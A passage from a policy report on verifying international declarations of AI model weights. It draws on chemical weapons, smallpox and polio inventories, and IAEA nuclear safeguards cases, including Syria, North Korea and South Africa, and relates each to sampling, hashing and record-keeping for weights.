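These figures assume that the party seals the list before anyone draws the sample and cannot influence the draw. If the party chose which entries to open, it could avoid the false ones indefinitely. A public source of random numbers, as in UNIDIR's silo proposal, would keep the party from influencing the draw. The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false entry. If a check worked only half the time, the inspectors would need about 540 checks instead of 272.

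Hashing the files for all 272 entries in the sample is feasible. About a fifth would be small adapters, and reading the rest in full would take four weeks over one ten-gigabit connection or three days over ten such connections. Running that many models would take much longer, and replaying training for all of them would be infeasible. Inspectors could hash the whole sample, run a few dozen of the models and replay a handful of training segments.

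However, a purely random sample would be a poor choice because a party is more likely to lie about one important model than about 15 random ones. The inspectors should run all 41 models on the filed list and sample only the checkpoints and adapters in the site record.

Inspectors may also find files that match no entry. Such a file could be a declared model that someone rounded to 4 bits or trained for one more step, since either change gives it a new hash. To find out, inspectors would need to test whether it was derived from a declared model. Sampling entries cannot reveal omissions. If the developer had left out a 1,501st set of weights before sealing the tree, inspectors could check all 1,500 entries and find nothing wrong.

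## What declarations of chemical weapons and virus stocks left out

The best evidence about what declarations leave out comes from older agreements under which missing items eventually turned up. Chemical weapons declarations, which governments have filed for almost 30 years, provide one of the longest records. Inspectors have confirmed nearly everything declared, but several declarations turned out to be badly incomplete.

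### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. *Article III* of the convention gives a new member 30 days to declare whether it has chemical weapons and to give their "precise location, aggregate quantity and detailed inventory". The member must list weapons it owns or possesses, as well as any located in a place under its jurisdiction or control. If one member stores weapons in another, both must declare them. A weights clause could borrow this wording to cover models held at home and abroad.

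The OPCW's *A. Declarations*, a section of the treaty's verification annex, requires the state to give each storage site's name and coordinates, a diagram showing the bunkers, and an inventory that includes empty munitions. Inspectors then visit the site, count what is there, compare it with the inventory, and attach seals or tags so they can detect changes on later visits. They return to watch the state destroy the weapons.

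Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023), the destruction of all declared stockpiles was complete in July 2023. That milestone did not cover undeclared weapons, and less than three years later inspectors in Syria examined bombs that had never been declared.

The convention treats industry differently because many of the chemicals have ordinary uses. It sorts them into three schedules. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics. Each state reports how much of each Schedule 3 chemical it produced, imported and exported in the previous year, and breaks down the trade by country, according to the treaty text in acts.co.za's *Declarations of aggregate national data*. It must also declare every plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes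 of such a chemical a year, according to acts.co.za's *Declarations of plant sites producing Schedule 3 chemicals*.

The trade figures give inspectors two accounts of the same shipment, much as separate filings by a developer and its cloud company would give two accounts of the same storage. The chemical comparison is stronger because it includes quantities. If one country reports exporting 500 tonnes and the other reports importing 300, someone has to explain the 200-tonne difference. Two companies could compare how many models they sent and received, but the totals would not show how many copies the recipient had made.

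The convention addresses suspected omissions through challenge inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for designers of AI agreements, explains that any member can request one if it believes another is breaking the rules. Inspectors can arrive at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority. However, the accused state can negotiate over the boundary of the site, shield sensitive equipment, and wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. Inspectors watch the exits in the meantime.

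No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria, where several governments said openly that the declaration was incomplete. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence sources, and loses face if inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. They propose that unusual activity on AI chips should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. That would help against hidden training, but storing a model uses no chips and so would not trigger an inspection. Scher and colleagues would allow 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but that number may matter less than whether any state is willing to request one.

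### Albania's forgotten bunker and Libya's hidden shells

Albania ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1994 but did not declare a stockpile until 2003. In late 2002 the authorities had found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly sulphur mustard, in a bunker in the mountains near Tirana. The communist government had acquired it in the 1970s, probably from China, and later governments apparently had few records of it. Albania finished destroying the stock in July 2007, the first state with declared chemical weapons to do so.

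The government had almost certainly forgotten about this stock. The people who bought the agent were long out of power, and the government reported the find without having been accused of anything. Sixteen tonnes is about 0.02% of the world's declared total, so a list can be over 99.9% complete by weight and still omit enough for an attack.

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004, after its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his weapons programmes. It declared about 25 tonnes of sulphur mustard and more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs. In late 2011, after rebels had overthrown Gaddafi, the new authorities told the OPCW about a stock that his government had not declared. Inspectors visited it in January 2012. It included 517 artillery shells and eight bombs filled with mustard, which Libya finished destroying in early 2014.

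Gaddafi's government declared over 3,500 empty bombs but left out more than 500 filled chemical shells, which inspectors did not find in seven years of work in Libya. Officials almost certainly hid them, since a government that could count its empty bombs is unlikely to have overlooked the filled shells.

### Syria's seventeen amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals out of Syria in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of all 27 facilities, so the operation succeeded for the chemicals and facilities that Syria had declared.

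The OPCW's staff soon found gaps and inconsistencies in the list and raised them with the Syrian authorities, and several member states voiced concern at a meeting in April 2014, according to the OPCW (2023). That month the Director-General announced a special team of experts. The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* describes the team's mandate as verifying whether Syria's declarations were "accurate and complete", the same two tests an inventory of model weights would have to pass.

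The team interviewed Syrian officials, studied documents and took samples at sites. According to the OPCW (2021), the team had held 24 rounds of consultations by March 2021, and Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, about once every five months. The additions included a production facility, four research sites, five chemical warfare agents and several thousand large munitions.

Samples were especially useful because chemicals leave traces. Al-Bab (2020), a website on Arab affairs, reported that Syria denied ever using one site to make chemical weapons. The OPCW replied that the evidence, including samples, indicated that nerve agents had been produced or loaded into weapons there.

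By May 2026, the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 problems it had reported with Syria's declaration since 2014. For more than a decade, inspectors could show that the declaration was false but could not establish what Syria should have declared.

### The finds after December 2024

Syrian rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report dated 24 May, said the organisation now had information on more than 100 others that might have been part of the programme. Since March 2025 its teams had visited over 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and collected 19 samples. At least four of the locations they visited could be sites that Syria should have declared.

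One set of samples came from decaying, buried barrels. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in the first batch, taken in August 2025, and another agent in a second batch from January 2026. In October 2025, the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called evidence of nerve agent at an undeclared site "alarming".

The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors working with the Syrian authorities discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in the country's northern coastal and central areas, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Hit 96.7, a broadcaster, reported that there were more than 70 rockets and bombs and that Syrian teams had also found raw ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026).

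The new government has since added these discoveries to the declaration. An OPCW document of 26 August lists one more production facility and two storage facilities, according to The New Region's *Syria says commenced destruction of Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In the same month, inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs, which Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) places in the treaty's category for unfilled munitions and related equipment. In late November the OPCW's Director-General praised "important progress" in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The Syrian government announced on 23 November that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

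The inspectors did this through access to sites, people who had worked on the programme and its archives, without needing a new detection technique. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents. By October the total had reached about 100,000 documents, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

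A cooperative government still cannot guarantee a complete list. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026) that he did not believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" would be possible, partly because Israeli air strikes had complicated the search. Items can also vanish after someone finds them. Syria reported 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, but they disappeared, and the army opened an investigation. Inspectors should record and seal an unlisted item as soon as they learn of it.

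### Telling an honest correction from a late confession

An amendment that corrects a mistake looks the same to outsiders as one that concedes a lie. Al-Bab noted that poor records or oversight might explain some of Syria's omissions, while others raised suspicions of concealment. Three kinds of evidence help to distinguish error from concealment. The first is whether the holder reported the item before anyone asked. The second is what the holder left out, since a careless clerk will miss trivial and important items alike, whereas a government hiding something will tend to omit what it values most. The third is whether people who knew about the item were still in charge when the government filed the list.

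Albania looks innocent on all three counts, whereas Assad's government looks guilty. It had used sarin, it was still led by the people who had built the programme, and it made most of its amendments after inspectors had questioned its declaration. Each amendment made the declaration more accurate but also gave inspectors another reason to doubt the rest of it.

Drafters of a weights agreement should expect late amendments even from honest companies. A developer that finds an old checkpoint in a forgotten backup two years after the baseline date should be able to report it without penalty, because otherwise its safest course is to say nothing. But if late reporting is never penalized, a dishonest party can leave its best models off the list and add each one just before inspectors reach it. A reasonable compromise is to end the leniency for any item once inspectors have asked about it or the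 place where it is stored. With each amendment, the holder should report who found the model, when, and why the first search missed it. If that search would have missed other files for the same reason, the holder should search again.

A party that repeatedly amends its list should eventually have to start over. The OPCW has done something similar in Syria, where it began a full reassessment intended to produce a complete inventory of the old programme, according to its *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

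### Iraq's missing records

Iraq shows the opposite error, in which inspectors count weapons that no longer exist. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq declared some and hid others. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, keeping few usable records, and it admitted to some of the destruction the following year.

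The UN's inspectors then had to work out what Iraq had destroyed. They dug up fragments, interviewed the people involved and compared production figures with known uses. The totals rarely matched. For example, an Iraqi air force document indicated that the force had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq's declaration said it had used 19,500. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that 6,500 bombs were therefore unaccounted for, and that they would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. He also warned the council not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed.

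The United States and Britain nevertheless cited such gaps in their case for war, and invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US set up to find the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had probably not resumed production. American troops did find about 5,000 old chemical munitions over the following years, most of them corroded and all apparently made before 1991. Iraq's claim to have nothing left was therefore wrong in detail, although the country had no active arsenal.

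"Unaccounted for" describes a gap in the records, which may or may not mean that a weapon is hidden. An AI agreement should use the term only in that sense and specify in advance what steps, such as interviews or extra inspections, would follow before any finding of a violation.

Companies might delete old models shortly before the baseline date, to hide them or to shorten their list, and inspectors would later find training logs for models that nobody could produce. Inspectors in Iraq could dig for bomb casings, but a deleted file may leave nothing comparable. Holders should therefore have to preserve all models above the threshold, and the records of how they made them, from the day the parties sign until inspectors have checked the first list. Proving that a model was deleted after that is a separate problem.

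### Smallpox in a cold room

Unlike bombs and shells, viruses multiply. A laboratory with one vial of live virus can grow as much as it wants, so the number of vials is a poor measure of what the holder could do. This makes a virus stock the closest physical counterpart to a file of model weights, which can also be copied.

Smallpox has the strictest inventory of any virus. In the mid-1970s, as the disease was disappearing, about 75 laboratories reported having the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded them to destroy or transfer their stocks, and since the 1980s it has authorised only two sites to hold it, one in Atlanta and one in Russia. An inspector who finds the virus anywhere else therefore knows it is unauthorised without consulting a list.

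On 1 July 2014, staff clearing out a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, found boxes of old vials in a cold room. Six of the 327 vials contained smallpox virus. For more than 30 years, the US government had said in good faith that all its smallpox virus was in Atlanta. The vials dated from the 1950s, and virus from two of the six still grew in culture. The building belonged to the National Institutes of Health, which had transferred the laboratory to the FDA in 1972.

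Officials destroyed the vials in 2015 while WHO representatives watched. A late find often means that nobody had searched properly before. When the National Institutes of Health meanwhile searched its other laboratories, it found more forgotten material, including plague bacteria and a bottle of the poison ricin about a century old.

Labels can also make a stock seem more dangerous than it is. In November 2021 a worker at a vaccine company's site in Pennsylvania found vials marked "smallpox". Tests showed that they contained vaccinia, the related virus used in the vaccine. File names can mislead too, since anyone can rename a file.

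### National searches for poliovirus

Far more laboratories have handled poliovirus, so the WHO asks each country to carry out a national survey rather than naming two sites. A coordinator lists the laboratories that might hold the virus, including those in universities, hospitals and vaccine companies, and sends each one a questionnaire. Staff check their catalogues and freezers, then report what they have. The country combines the answers into a national inventory. Any laboratory that holds the material must destroy it, send it to an approved facility or obtain approval to keep it under strict containment.

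The hardest poliovirus material to find is in samples collected for other purposes. A stool sample taken to study another disease, in a place where polio was circulating at the time, may contain live virus without its owner knowing. The WHO therefore asks laboratories to consider where and when they collected each sample, as well as what the label says. A company may similarly hold a downloaded or inherited model whose abilities it has never tested, and it would not report that model if asked only about "dangerous models".

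Holders also have to repeat their searches when the definition changes. Health authorities declared wild type 2 poliovirus eradicated in 2015, and in April 2016 countries stopped using the live type 2 vaccine in routine immunisation. From then on, laboratories also had to contain the weakened vaccine strain, so those that had already searched for the wild virus had to search again. If an AI agreement lowered its compute threshold, every holder would have to do the same.

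A high response rate to such a survey can mislead. If 980 out of 1,000 laboratories reply, the 20 that do not are more likely than the others to be closed, disorganised or unwilling, so they matter disproportionately. A reply also shows only that someone filled in the form. The cold room in Bethesda belonged to a working government laboratory with competent staff, which would probably have replied to any survey. An inspectorate should therefore revisit a random sample of the holders that reported nothing and search some of their storage itself.

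### How far the comparison with weights holds

An honest company would find its models more easily than an honest laboratory finds its vials, because software can search a storage system for large files overnight, while someone has to open each freezer by hand. Old backup tapes, disconnected drives and the accounts of closed companies are the most like freezers, so the first search should concentrate on them.

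A dishonest holder of model weights could hide them much more easily than Assad's government could hide chemical weapons, because a weights file leaves no traces in the soil for a laboratory to find years after its removal. The chemical convention also allows up to five days between the warning and the moment inspectors enter a site. Guards at the gates can stop lorries in that time, but the holder could send the 2-terabyte example model over a ten-gigabit connection more than 260 times. Inspectors would need to preserve network and storage records from the moment of notice, and even then they might learn only that a large amount of encrypted data had moved.

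Restricting storage to named sites, as the WHO did with smallpox, could work for a few models. The parties might agree to store the most dangerous unreleased models only at two or three approved facilities, so that any copy elsewhere would itself be a violation. This restriction would not suit commercial models, because a company that serves millions of customers needs copies in many data centres.

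People and documents are the sources of evidence from chemical weapons cases that would apply best to model weights. The new authorities in Libya and Syria opened sites that their predecessors had kept closed, and in Syria former experts and the programme's archives helped fill gaps in what was known. Training a frontier model also involves many people and leaves records such as payrolls, chip bookings and electricity bills. Those records would show that a model had once existed, but not whether any copy remained.

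## How nuclear inspectors test whether a declaration is complete

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes estimate what a complete declaration should contain, which the chemical inspectors in Syria could not do, because physics limits how much plutonium a reactor can make and how much enriched uranium a plant can produce. They can then compare the estimate with the country's list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which does this work, learned in the early 1990s how much the calculation depends on old records and on the inspected state's help.

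### From declared material to the whole state

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows a standard text from the early 1970s. The state files an initial report of its material, and inspectors then compare their own measurements with the operators' accounts. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, calls this accounting the agency's basic method, complemented by "containment and surveillance" (mainly seals and cameras). In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

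The standard agreement required a state to report all its nuclear material, so it covered undeclared material too. But for about two decades, inspectors mostly visited agreed points inside declared plants. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it did not do so to look for undeclared material until 1993.

Inspections in Iraq showed the weakness of this routine. Inspectors regularly visited the country's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not entered.

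In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can choose to sign. A training series from the US government laboratory PNNL, which includes *South Africa*, traces the protocol to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. A state with a protocol in force must also report activities that involve no nuclear material but help produce it, such as making centrifuge parts, and describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' if they are already on the site, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium and plutonium.

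The agency also began to evaluate each state as a whole, roughly once a year, instead of plant by plant. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three kinds of information used: the state's own reports, inspection results, and other material such as scientific papers, news reports and information from other governments. Analysts look for contradictions among these sources. For example, a state might report no work on centrifuges while its engineers publish papers on the subject.

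If the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material in a state, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still evaluating another 63 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. Nearly 30 years after the protocol was introduced, then, little more than half of the states with both agreements receive the broader conclusion. The number was also 75 in 2024. For 61 other states that year, the IAEA could conclude only that their declared material remained in peaceful use.

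The agency can fail to reach a conclusion about a country without accusing it of a violation. The European Union attributes the missing conclusion for Ukraine to conditions outside Ukrainian control that prevent inspectors from reaching some declared material. Iran's case is more serious because it has refused access. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) says that the agency cannot draw a conclusion for 2025 about material it could not verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran had declared this uranium, so even a list that inspectors have checked becomes less useful once they can no longer visit.

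### Balancing the books

Nuclear accounting resembles a shop's stocktake. For any plant and any period:

inventory difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be present according to the books, and the last is the amount staff measure. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,900. The books show 600 kilograms, but staff measure only 594, so the inventory difference is 6 kilograms.

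The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. A 6-kilogram shortfall in a plant's plutonium balance may not mean that any is missing. Plutonium sticks to the insides of pipes, waste drums are hard to measure, and every sample and weighing has a small error. If the errors in the balance have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, or 0.5% of the plutonium received, a plant that had lost nothing would still show a shortfall of more than 6 kilograms over a quarter of the time.

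Inspectors who want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm would have to ignore any difference below 16.5 kilograms, which is 1.645 standard deviations. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it were at least twice that size, or 33 kilograms, enough for about four bombs by the agency's measure. To detect the loss of 8 kilograms with the same confidence, they would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.12% of the plutonium received.

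The problem is worse at larger plants, because measurement errors tend to rise with the amount of material handled. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reviews the record of safeguards at such plants. In 2003, Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had accumulated a shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, about 3% of what it had handled. Officials recalculated a few months later and reduced the figure to 59 kilograms.

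The US government had an even larger gap. In 1996 it published an account of all the plutonium it had owned since 1944. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Facilities*, a chapter of that account, puts the total produced and acquired by September 1994 at 111.4 tonnes. Known removals, such as nuclear tests, waste, radioactive decay and transfers abroad, accounted for about 9.2 tonnes. That should have left 102.2 tonnes, but the measured stock was about 99.4. The department's *Plutonium Removals*, another chapter, reports the missing 2.8 tonnes as the cumulative inventory difference.

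In a later update, the U.S. Department of Energy put this difference at 2.5% of production, or 2.8 tonnes, which is 350 significant quantities. There is no public evidence that anyone stole a substantial part of it. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* points to gaps in the records from the first 25 years of production, and to earlier underestimates of how much plutonium had gone into waste. According to Inside Defense, the government revised the cumulative difference down to 2.4 tonnes in 2012, a reduction of 50 significant quantities.

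The United States had strong reasons to keep track of this material and no one to deceive by publishing the gap. As with Iraq's unaccounted-for bombs, the gap did not prove a violation. The IAEA treats a gap as a reason to look further, and its most instructive investigations began with one or with a similar mismatch.

### North Korea in 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the government filed its initial report on 4 May. The report listed a nearly finished plant for reprocessing, in which workers dissolve used reactor fuel and extract the plutonium, leaving radioactive waste. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, using fuel from a small reactor at Nyongbyon. *Presentations by David Albright* puts the declared product at only about 100 grams of plutonium.

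Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is made up of heavier isotopes, which are forms of the element with more neutrons. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should therefore match each other, and both should match the reactor's operating history.

Inspectors can also date reprocessing from the plutonium it produces. One of the isotopes, plutonium-241, slowly decays into a different element, americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago that happened. The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% after one year and about 16% after three. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only in 1990, every sample should have given the same date, but the samples reportedly gave several.

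By July the results contradicted the declaration. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) lists two mismatches. The plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and waste did not match each other or the claim of a single campaign. The agency concluded that it could not rule out additional plutonium, in "grams or kilograms". Grams would be harmless, but Albright says the upper end of that range might have been enough for one or two weapons.

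To narrow the range, the inspectors needed operating records and samples from two sites that they believed held nuclear waste. They had briefly visited one in September 1992, a military-controlled building that appeared to have one storey, and later learned that it had an underground level. North Korea refused a second visit, arguing that the building was a military site and that the agency was relying on third-party information. The agency replied that military status did not exempt a site from inspection.

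In February 1993 the agency formally requested access to the two sites under its power to make special inspections. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Almost 30 years later, the IAEA (2022) still could not verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete. A few samples had been enough to show that the list was wrong, but the agency never got the cooperation it needed to correct it.

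### South Africa from 1991 to 1993

South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991. The country had enriched uranium for more than a decade without full international inspection, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. VERTIC (2021), a non-profit organisation that studies verification, calls this the only practical experience of trying to establish how much fissile material such an enrichment programme had produced.

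Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount of product with a higher share of uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium, called tails. Apart from losses in the equipment, all the uranium-235 that enters the plant ends up in the product or the tails. Inspectors who know the input and the tails can therefore calculate how much product the plant made.

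Small errors in measuring the tails cause large errors in the calculated product. If a plant turns 100 tonnes of natural uranium into half a tonne of product and 99.5 tonnes of tails, an error of 0.05 percentage points in the tails' uranium-235 content changes the calculated amount of uranium-235 in the product by about 50 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as significant.

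South Africa's managers measured their enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the tails, which they considered almost worthless. A participant interviewed in PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa* says this made a uranium-235 balance impossible. The agency's team calculated one anyway and found apparent discrepancies at both of the country's enrichment plants.

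The team therefore tried to reconstruct production at the older plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium. South Africa first offered only the plant's operating records, but the team judged these insufficient. South Africa then provided the accounting records, the history of uranium transfers and imports, and data on electricity use since 1980. Safeguards agreements require states to keep such records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team checked records at random and closely studied the periods when output had changed. It found the records consistent with each other and with the declared production, and saw no evidence that the list was incomplete.

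On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. It had completed six devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. Workers had removed all the highly enriched uranium from the weapons, melted it down and returned it to the civilian atomic energy corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. South Africa's initial declaration listed the uranium, but the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the declaration did not mention the weapons programme.

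The inspectors had already visited one of the programme's sites without learning its purpose. In 1992 they asked to see a target range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. They found a metal building with a concrete ramp, took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had indeed never carried out a test, but the site had two shafts, completed in 1976 and 1977, for underground nuclear explosions.

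After the announcement, the agency's team re-examined the production figures with better access. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the team examined many thousands of the older plant's records, as well as technical reports on chemical losses in its equipment, and that this greatly reduced the discrepancy. The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given its equipment and operating periods, and found this consistent with the declared amount.

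The word "consistent" allowed for a large uncertainty in South Africa's declaration. Outside analysts calculated that poor data on the tails left an uncertainty of about 256 kilograms of uranium-235 in the plant's highly enriched product, or some ten significant quantities. The agency accepted the declaration because the records, samples, visits and the government's behaviour all supported it. South Africa still did not receive the broader conclusion until the agency's statement for 2010, according to the Belfer Center, 19 years after its first declaration.

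### Which of these methods would work on a file

The balances were possible because matter is conserved, so plutonium taken from a plant is missing from the closing stock. This principle applies least to weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. Suppose the example developer starts a year with 1,500 sets of weights, makes 200 more and deletes 50. The books show 1,650 sets, and inspectors find all of them, so the inventory difference is zero. It would still be zero if an engineer had copied the most capable model to a drive at home.

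A balance of distinct sets could still show that some are missing. If the books showed 1,650 sets and inspectors found 1,640, the developer would have to explain what happened to the other ten. Someone might have deleted them routinely without recording it, or moved them to another site. Computing power is better suited to a true balance, because a chip can perform only a limited number of operations in a day.

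Model weights offer a partial counterpart to the isotopic evidence. They contain evidence of a model's descent, although nothing in a weights file decays at a known rate and anyone can change the file's date. Inspectors could use this evidence much as they used the plutonium samples in North Korea, to find an omission by examining only declared files. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model from scratch, but a comparison of weights shows that the model shares an ancestor with another model on the list. If that ancestor is neither on the list nor public, the list is incomplete or the developer has deleted a model without recording it.

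The test fails if the undeclared model was used only as a teacher for other models. It also fails if the developer leaves out the whole family of related models, because the risk of detection comes from declaring some of the hidden model's descendants. Similarly, North Korea might have avoided detection for longer if it had presented no plutonium or waste for sampling.

Large plants gave the inspectors places to visit and limited how much could be produced. Training a frontier model likewise needs a large data centre, and inspectors could estimate how much training its chips could have done. In South Africa, however, the limit on production also limited the stock, because every kilogram of enriched uranium had to come from a plant or an import. A limit on training restricts how many new models a party could have made, but not how many copies it has.

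Records are the easiest part of the nuclear method to apply to AI. The South African team benefited from documents kept for ordinary purposes, such as electricity data and financial accounts, because anyone falsifying the uranium records would have had to make them all agree. The bills and chip bookings from a training run could provide the same check. Five years would be too short a retention period, however. South Africa's older records survived by luck, and a dispute over a model could arise long after its developer had stopped using it.

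The duty to keep records should also cover items that nobody values. The worst gaps in South Africa concerned the tails. The weapons programme had also kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it received, because staff regarded it as ordinary metal. Developers may be equally careless about abandoned training runs and failed experiments. A log of these would help inspectors account for a data centre's capacity, even if no resulting model was capable enough to list.

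Some records are dangerous to keep. The IAEA's team recommended that South Africa destroy its remaining weapons archive after three months, because the documents could have helped someone build a bomb. Keeping training code and detailed research notes carries a similar risk, since they could help a thief reproduce a model. An agreement could require developers to keep this material under seal at their own sites and send inspectors only the records of dates, chips and electricity.

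Cooperation affected the outcomes in South Africa and North Korea more than any measurement did. The IAEA found discrepancies in both countries, but South Africa opened its buildings and archives to inspectors, while North Korea denied them access. South Africa had also already given up its weapons, so it had little to protect. A company or government that still wanted to use an undeclared model would have a much stronger reason to obstruct an inspection.

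### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Several specialists have rejected the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn called nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework, Chatham House published an article arguing that the nuclear model would not work, and Ian Stewart questioned it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Krawec writes that such critics often address the organisation as a whole and cite differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states.

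Krawec examines 24 of the tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, looks for an AI equivalent of each, and considers how difficult that equivalent would be to introduce. Several of the tools do not depend on measuring radioactive material, so the physical differences between uranium and software would not rule them out. Krawec takes no position on whether AI needs its own IAEA.

Krawec rates a public database of information about AI development as highly feasible. The IAEA's own system collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build a similar system to track AI development without permission from any government or company. Inspectors could then compare the database with a company's declaration of its model weights. If the company's staff had published results from an internal model that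 inspectors could not match to any declared entry, the inspectors could ask the company which entry it was. The database would not help them find a model that nobody had mentioned in public.

Voluntary reporting by developers receives a middle rating because it depends on their willingness to report. The physical inventory listing, the tool closest to a weights declaration, receives a low rating. At a nuclear plant, this listing itemises all the material by type, quantity, form and location. Krawec's AI equivalent lists a data centre's hardware, including chips, memory, storage and cooling systems. Its rating is low because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

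An agreement that created such a body would remove that obstacle. A greater difficulty is that inspectors have no equivalent of the IAEA's material balance for copies of weights. The IAEA uses each physical inventory listing to calculate this balance, which can show that the list is wrong even if every item on it is genuine. The critics are therefore right that an inventory of weights would lack a check that gives a nuclear inventory much of its value, but their objection doesn't refute Krawec's case for comparing several sources of information.

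The agency's history is also a reason for caution about those other sources. Krawec credits nuclear safeguards with significant success, but the agency missed Iraq's programme before 1991. As Wasil and colleagues recount, it was an Iranian opposition group that publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. They add that the IAEA can only report a violation, and any sanctions or military action are left to the UN Security Council and its members.

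The IAEA has never had to establish whether a great power's declaration was complete. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France from comprehensive safeguards, and the inspections they do accept exclude their weapons programmes. The United States published its 1996 plutonium account voluntarily. An AI agreement would depend above all on declarations from the United States and China, and would require both governments to accept more openness than either has accepted for the material in its nuclear weapons.

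## Checking the list against computing power

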